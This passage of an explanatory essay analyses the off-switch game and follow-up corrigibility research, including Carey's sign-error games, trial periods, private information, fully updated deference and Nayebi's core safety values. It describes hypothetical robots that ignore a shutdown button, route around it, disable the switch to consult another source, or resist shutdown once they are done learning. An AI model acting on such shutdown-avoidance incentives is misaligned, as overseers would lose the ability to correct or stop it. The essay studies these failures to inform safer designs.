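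The contrast between the rational owner and the random one leads to a general formula. Let μ be the robot's average estimate of U, and let C stand for a correction, in which the human overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, she corrects the robot by stopping it. If μ is negative, she corrects it by letting it go ahead. The average of π(U) × U equals the average of π times μ, plus the covariance of π and U, a measure of how closely her permission follows the action's value. When μ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act, worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves the covariance minus μ times the chance that she stops the robot. When μ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, worth 0, which leaves the covariance minus |μ| times the chance that she lets it go ahead. In both cases

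Δ = Cov(π, U) − |μ| × Pr(C)

For the papers and a rational owner this gives 4.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 4, as before.

Theorem 2 applies to a robot whose belief about U is normally distributed, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The covariance then equals σ²E[π′], where π′ is the slope of π, or how fast the chance of permission rises as the action gets better. So

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

The second term, |μ|Pr(C), is what the robot would lose if corrections came just as often but at random, like the lightning. The first term is what it gains because corrections are not random. This gain is large when the robot is very unsure (large σ²) and the human's choices respond strongly to what is good for her (large E[π′]). If, on average, she were more likely to permit worse actions, the first term would be negative and the robot would never defer. The formula is correct, although the paper's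 proof also swaps the cases of positive and negative μ.

The belief about the papers has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12, so a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation is a fair comparison. For a rational human, π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, and E[π′] is the height of the bell curve there, about 0.0314. The first term is therefore 4.53. The robot expects her to stop it 37 per cent of the time, so the second term is 1.48 and Δ is about 3.05. Δ falls to 0.33 if the standard deviation is 4, and to 0.02 if it is 2. Theorem 1 still holds at 2, but even a slight chance of human error would stop the robot from deferring.

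A robot that doesn't defer isn't always dangerous. If μ is negative and the human is unreliable, the robot switches itself off. If μ is exactly 0, it loses nothing by deferring, so it defers however unreliable the human is. The worrying case is a robot that expects its action to do good, has little doubt about it and considers human judgement unreliable.

### The cost of extra uncertainty

Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants can make it more likely to defer, but also less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who builds a robot for customers she hasn't met. She knows roughly how preferences vary among them, and the robot will get a noisy signal of what its own customer wants. She could program it to treat the signal as noisier than it is. In their simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to defer, but the robot was most useful to its customers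 when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted.

The shredding example shows one way the extra doubt does harm. Suppose the evidence justifies 99 per cent confidence, the owner gives a wrong answer one time in ten, and the designer has limited the robot to 80 per cent confidence. The robot calculates that asking yields 6.8 and shredding yields 4, so it asks. At the justified 99 per cent, asking yields 8.89 and shredding yields 9.7. The robot therefore loses about 0.8 on average each time, because it lets a fairly careless owner overrule a well-founded judgement.

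A robot that is unsure what its owner wants also makes worse proposals. It might have ten ways to tidy her study, one worth +10 to her and the others −20 each, and be so unsure of her tastes that it picks one at random. A rational owner will refuse nine proposals out of ten. She avoids harm, but her average benefit is 1, whereas a robot that had used the evidence might have got her close to 10. In the simulations, a given incentive to defer reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. "The Off-Switch Game" concludes that human oversight will be harder to maintain as machines make more complex decisions.

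This trade-off weakens any hope that companies will make robots deferential just by trying to build good products. Up to the level that the evidence warrants, uncertainty makes the robot both more useful and easier to stop. Beyond that level, each increase in deference makes the product less useful, and a competitor can choose to sell a more useful, less deferential one.

### Later versions of the game

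The bell curve and the noisily rational human are convenient but not especially realistic assumptions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) set out to do without them in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They treat a human who errs as a rational player whose utility function has temporarily changed sign, so that she picks the worse option on purpose. They can do this because, with only two options, every mistake is a choice of the worse one. The robot then needs just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the human chooses correctly in each of those cases.

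The value of deferring depends on which kind of mistake the owner makes. In the example, deferring yields 8 times the chance that she permits a good shredding, minus 4 times the chance that she permits a bad one. If she permits everything, asking is worth 4, the same as not asking. If she never permits a bad shredding but refuses more than half of the good ones, asking is worth less than 4, so the robot bypasses her even though she errs only on the side of caution.

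The five numbers are enough only if mistakes are equally likely at every level of stakes, among good actions and, separately, among bad ones. A noisily rational human breaks this condition because she makes more mistakes when little is at stake, so the formula understates the value of deferring to her. The result is therefore less general than the paper suggests, though it does cover any shape of belief.

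In both papers, the robot starts with a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the robot learns that belief. The human first sends a message containing her choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these choices to estimate her whole utility function and how uncertain that estimate is, and only then decides whether to try a new recipe, leave things alone or ask her. The main results still hold. A robot never disables its switch when the human is rational, and if she sometimes errs, it defers only if it is uncertain about her utility. If sending messages carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to a rational human.

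The paper also reports 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices in each message. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility, as the paper says a standard neural network would, never deferred. This follows almost directly from the theorem, because a robot with a single estimate expects to gain nothing by asking someone who might be wrong. Robots using three other methods that tracked their uncertainty did defer, and at similar rates, so in practice even a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none.

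*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a follow-up by the same authors, applies the idea to the way companies train language models. Human raters usually have to say which of two answers is better, even when they can't compare them. Such a rater may choose differently on another day, and a machine that learns from her choices will infer that she makes mistakes, which gives it less reason to defer to her in the off-switch game. The signalling game also assumes that human and robot start with the same correct beliefs about what people might want, which Benavoli and colleagues concede is unlikely in real applications.

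## Where the off-switch game's guarantee fails

Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues set out the idea in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, restates it as four conditions:

1. The machine has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button.
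2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.

The off-switch game mainly concerns the second and third conditions. In the game, a refusal stops the robot automatically, and the robot can't build successors. Theorem 1 shows that if the human is rational, the robot loses nothing by leaving its switch alone and waiting for her decision. This guarantee depends on assumptions about what the robot believes, how it learns, what the human knows and where else the robot could get its information, and critics have challenged all of them.

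### A sign error that no instruction can correct

The off-switch game belongs to a family of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Ryan Carey's 2018 conference paper challenges the assumption that the robot's model of human preferences includes the true ones as a possibility. Carey points out that an off switch is meant for situations where everything else has failed, possibly including the code that does the learning.

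In his first game, a human recommends an action and the robot decides whether to follow the recommendation. A safe action is worth 1 to her. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ stands for her preferences and is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Only she knows θ. The robot is meant to have this formula, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its programmers made a sign error and gave it 2 + 52θ instead. The robot doesn't know this could have happened.

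| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |

A robot with the correct formula needs her advice, because the risky action is worth −24 on average but is the better choice when θ is 0. The faulty robot prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so it ignores her. It can't learn from her recommendation either, because it assumes that she occasionally picks an action at random, less than 1 per cent of the time, and it treats any recommendation of the safe action as one of these random picks.

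In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1. She loses 50 in each of these, which reduces the game's expected value by 2.5. At best, she gains 2 in 50 per cent of cases and 1 in the other 45 per cent, so her average is at most 1 + 0.45 − 2.5 = −1.05, and no advice she could give would make the game worth playing.

Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can press after the robot has chosen the risky action but before it does any harm. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty robot expects carrying on to be worth 2 or 54, so it ignores the button too, and the game still has a negative value. Theorem 1 doesn't help, because under it the robot has a positive reason to defer only if it thinks its action might be harmful.

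Hard-coding the robot to obey every shutdown order solves the problem, at least at first. The human can always recommend the safe action and press the button if the robot does anything else. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. She could raise the average to 1.45 by allowing the risky action whenever θ is 0.

But suppose the robot can also reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the button. The faulty robot takes that route, because even a careful human might press the button by mistake. The game's value is negative again. Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive:

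- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty robot now shuts down, but so does the working one, and the human gets nothing from either.
- **Utility indifference.** Under this proposal by Stuart Armstrong, a robot that shuts down receives whatever it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the button has a small cost. It fails if avoiding the button brings even a trivial gain, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

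A defender of the off-switch game could reply that the robot should have doubted its formula. Suppose the faulty robot saw a 10 per cent chance of a sign error, and that the human picks at random one time in a hundred. If she recommended the safe action, the robot would become about 91 per cent sure that the risky action was harmful, and it would obey. Even a 1 per cent doubt would be enough. Carey's result therefore depends on the robot having ruled out the truth completely.

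Carey replies that nobody can build a robot with doubts about everything that might matter. Reasoning over all possible worlds and values takes far too much computation, so programmers will have to use approximations, which may contain errors. A wrong starting belief about θ, or a mistake in how the robot weighs the future, could cause the same trouble as the sign error. This is a good answer, since an off switch matters most for errors that nobody anticipated.

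### A trial period and what it misses

A few months before Carey's paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, 2017) examined robots with flawed models. The simulated robots chose among ten actions and tried to learn which features of an action mattered to a human. Robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often, and sometimes served the human worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still learned what the human wanted. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot an overly complex model rather than an overly simple one.

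They also propose a trial period to test the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say. For each one, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action given those preferences. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying indefinitely.

Suppose a robot's model assumes that a cup of coffee gets steadily better or worse as it gets larger. The robot will then predict that everyone orders the smallest or the largest cup. If its owner keeps ordering a medium, the model can't explain her choices, so the robot fails the check and keeps following her orders. In the simulations, robots whose models were missing features did better with a trial period, while robots with complete models did equally well with or without one.

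The check should also catch Carey's sign error in the cases where it does harm, because no value of θ in the faulty robot's model would explain why anyone recommends the safe action. Carey accepts that a trial period can stop a bad plan, but he describes an error it would miss. A human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, which the robot's software treats as the same action. The robot's predictions of her choices therefore look perfect during the trial, but once it chooses for itself, it performs the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will pass the trial and never shut down afterwards.

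Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module whose code engineers can verify. The module should be able to override the rest of the system, and the robot should have no incentive to damage it and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much of the other code is wrong. He thinks it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within CIRL. Judging from his games, the module would be the easy part, and the hard part would be removing the robot's incentive to get around it, which he has no satisfactory way to do.

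Russell and his co-authors do not appear to have published a direct reply to Carey's games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed the effects of a misspecified model as future work.

### Robots that mistrust the answer

A robot with a sound model of human preferences may still have no reason to defer if it doubts that it will act correctly on the answer it gets. Neth argues that an advanced robot would have such doubts because it would know it is a physical system whose reasoning can go wrong. Suppose the shredding robot is 99 per cent sure that its owner wants her old papers gone. She always answers correctly, but the robot makes the final decision after hearing her, and sometimes it does the opposite of what she wants. If it expects to do this more than about 2 per cent of the time, it does better to shred the papers without asking.

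The robot may also doubt the answer itself. It might mishear her, or she might be lying, perhaps to herself. Neth considers programming the robot to take people at their word, but rejects the idea because a robot that can't account for being misled would be bad at many real tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray each other.

Whether the robot defers then depends on its starting beliefs. Russell wanted to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. Neth replies that they now have to specify the right starting beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. He borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot confident enough in the plan might carry it out without asking anyone.

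Neth concedes that a robot might still defer in most cases, but answers that a single failure could be irreversible and that people send misleading signals all the time. His argument refutes the guarantee, but it doesn't show that failures would be common, because he doesn't estimate how often a well-designed robot would fail to defer.

### Private information

Theorem 1 also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Russell helped to test this assumption as a co-author of Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has a piece of code for the job, written for one version or the other, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.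 Running the code has these values, while not running it is worth 0:

| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks first, the human should refuse if she has version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree if she has version 2.0, where it is worth +2. Their average result is 1. If the robot instead runs the older code at once and asks only about the newer code, she knows which code it has whenever it asks. She then agrees only if she has version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75, the best they can achieve without talking. So a robot whose only goal is to serve a perfectly rational human should run the code without asking her half the time here.

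Letting the two communicate never makes them worse off, but the effect on deference depends on who shares information. If the robot can report everything it observes, it can always defer without loss, and in this example the average rises to 2. If she can tell the robot everything she observes, the average is also 2, but the robot never needs to defer.

Partial communication can make the robot wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the robot one more possible message changes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Giving the human more information can have a similar effect. In a version of the file game with three operating systems, the robot always asks when the human sees only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the best plan has the robot run one kind of code without asking. The average result rises from 1 to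 4/3 because the extra information makes a better combination of outcomes possible, but only if the robot sometimes acts alone.

In these games, the robot bypasses the human only when this gives her a higher payoff on average. Garber and colleagues still count this as a failure because the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about, so a robot that avoids shutdown to increase them could do harm. They don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

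### After the robot has learned what it can

The off-switch game lasts one round, while a real machine could keep learning for years. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a robot uncertain about human preferences will defer only while people can still teach it something. Once it has learned all it can, it will act as if its objective were fixed. A robot that foresees this already has a reason to avoid shutdown, because staying on would let it finish learning and then act. He calls this the problem of "fully updated deference".

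Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with a robot that thinks people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, and that each is equally likely. If it guesses, it can expect half of the best possible result. If it expects people to achieve 80 per cent of that result themselves after switching it off, it prefers shutdown to guessing. But it would do better still by staying on, finding out which they want and making it. If people want something else, the robot will never learn this, because it has ruled that possibility out.

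Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a related limit. In their model, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her use of the off switch. If it had another source, they write, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. Suppose the shredding robot is 80 per cent sure that its owner doesn't need the papers, and she gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Asking her would yield 6.8. If her diary reliably showed whether she needed the papers, disabling the switch and reading the diary would yield 8. If she never made mistakes, asking her would also yield 8, and the robot would gain nothing by reading the diary.

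Russell replied to Yudkowsky, and Alexander's essay includes the exchange. Russell mainly argues that the paperclip robot goes wrong only because its designers gave the true answer a probability of zero, which they should never do. He adds that "keep observing" is itself an action, so the robot has a reason to ask permission for that too, unless observing is certain to be harmless. He also argues that small errors would be tolerable, since a robot whose objective gave people at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had would probably still serve them far better than they could serve themselves.

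Yudkowsky answers that the robot doesn't have to be certain of anything false. It stops learning when it expects that more evidence wouldn't be worth gathering, and he thinks any learning rule people can now write down would have led it far from what they want by then. If someone did find a perfect rule, the robot would serve people well but still wouldn't let them switch it off.

Russell's point about small errors is weaker than it looks, because he measures the error by how much people lose, which makes a small error harmless by definition. But he had told Pinker that a powerful machine can push anything missing from its objective to an extreme, so an objective that is 99.9 per cent complete might deliver far less than 99.9 per cent of the value. His main point is stronger, but it holds only if designers can avoid ruling out the truth, and Carey doubts that they can. Alexander likewise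 thinks the central question in the debate is whether the robot's picture of human preferences could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct.

### Deference as a separate goal

If a robot's reasons to defer can disappear when its beliefs are wrong, designers could make deference a goal in its own right. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), using a version of Garber and colleagues' game. The robot has five goals, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its job. Their weights are far enough apart that doing the job well can't make up for failing to defer.

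The robot scores +1 on the first goal, deference, if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. Suppose each point of deference counts for 100 and each point of task value for 1. Acting without approval then scores 200 less on deference than waiting. In Carey's game, the faulty robot expects to gain at most 54 by ignoring the human, so it waits, even though its formula is still wrong. It would also wait in the file game, which would leave the human somewhat worse off.

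Nayebi describes the framework as the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". The claim is fair for a single round with correctly specified goals. But a robot that always waits for a human's decision would also wait for the decision of the toddler in the self-driving car. The proof that people benefit overall assumes that the human is vigilant and switches the robot off whenever her evidence suggests that its action would do more harm than good.

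Nayebi also allows for robots that learn the five scores imperfectly, and proves that the probability of a safety failure is at most proportional to the size of the errors. If the deference score were reversed in sign, however, this limit would exceed 100 per cent and guarantee nothing. Carey's objection therefore still applies, though designers would have to get a few fairly simple scores right instead of a complete model of human preferences.

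Nayebi lists several practical limits. Existing measures of truthfulness and side effects work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, but not yet for agents that use tools for hours. Designers must set the gaps between the weights by hand, and the measure of irreversible effects doesn't yet extend to robots with a continuous range of movements. Nayebi also proves that no general test can determine whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever violate corrigibility, although a test can check a fixed number of steps.

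The proof for games of many rounds has a further restriction, which follows from its definitions. The gaps between the weights must exceed a quantity that grows with the weights and with how much the robot values the future. This is possible only if the robot gives each round less than a ninth of the weight of the previous round. The proof therefore doesn't cover robots that plan far ahead, which have the most to lose from being switched off.
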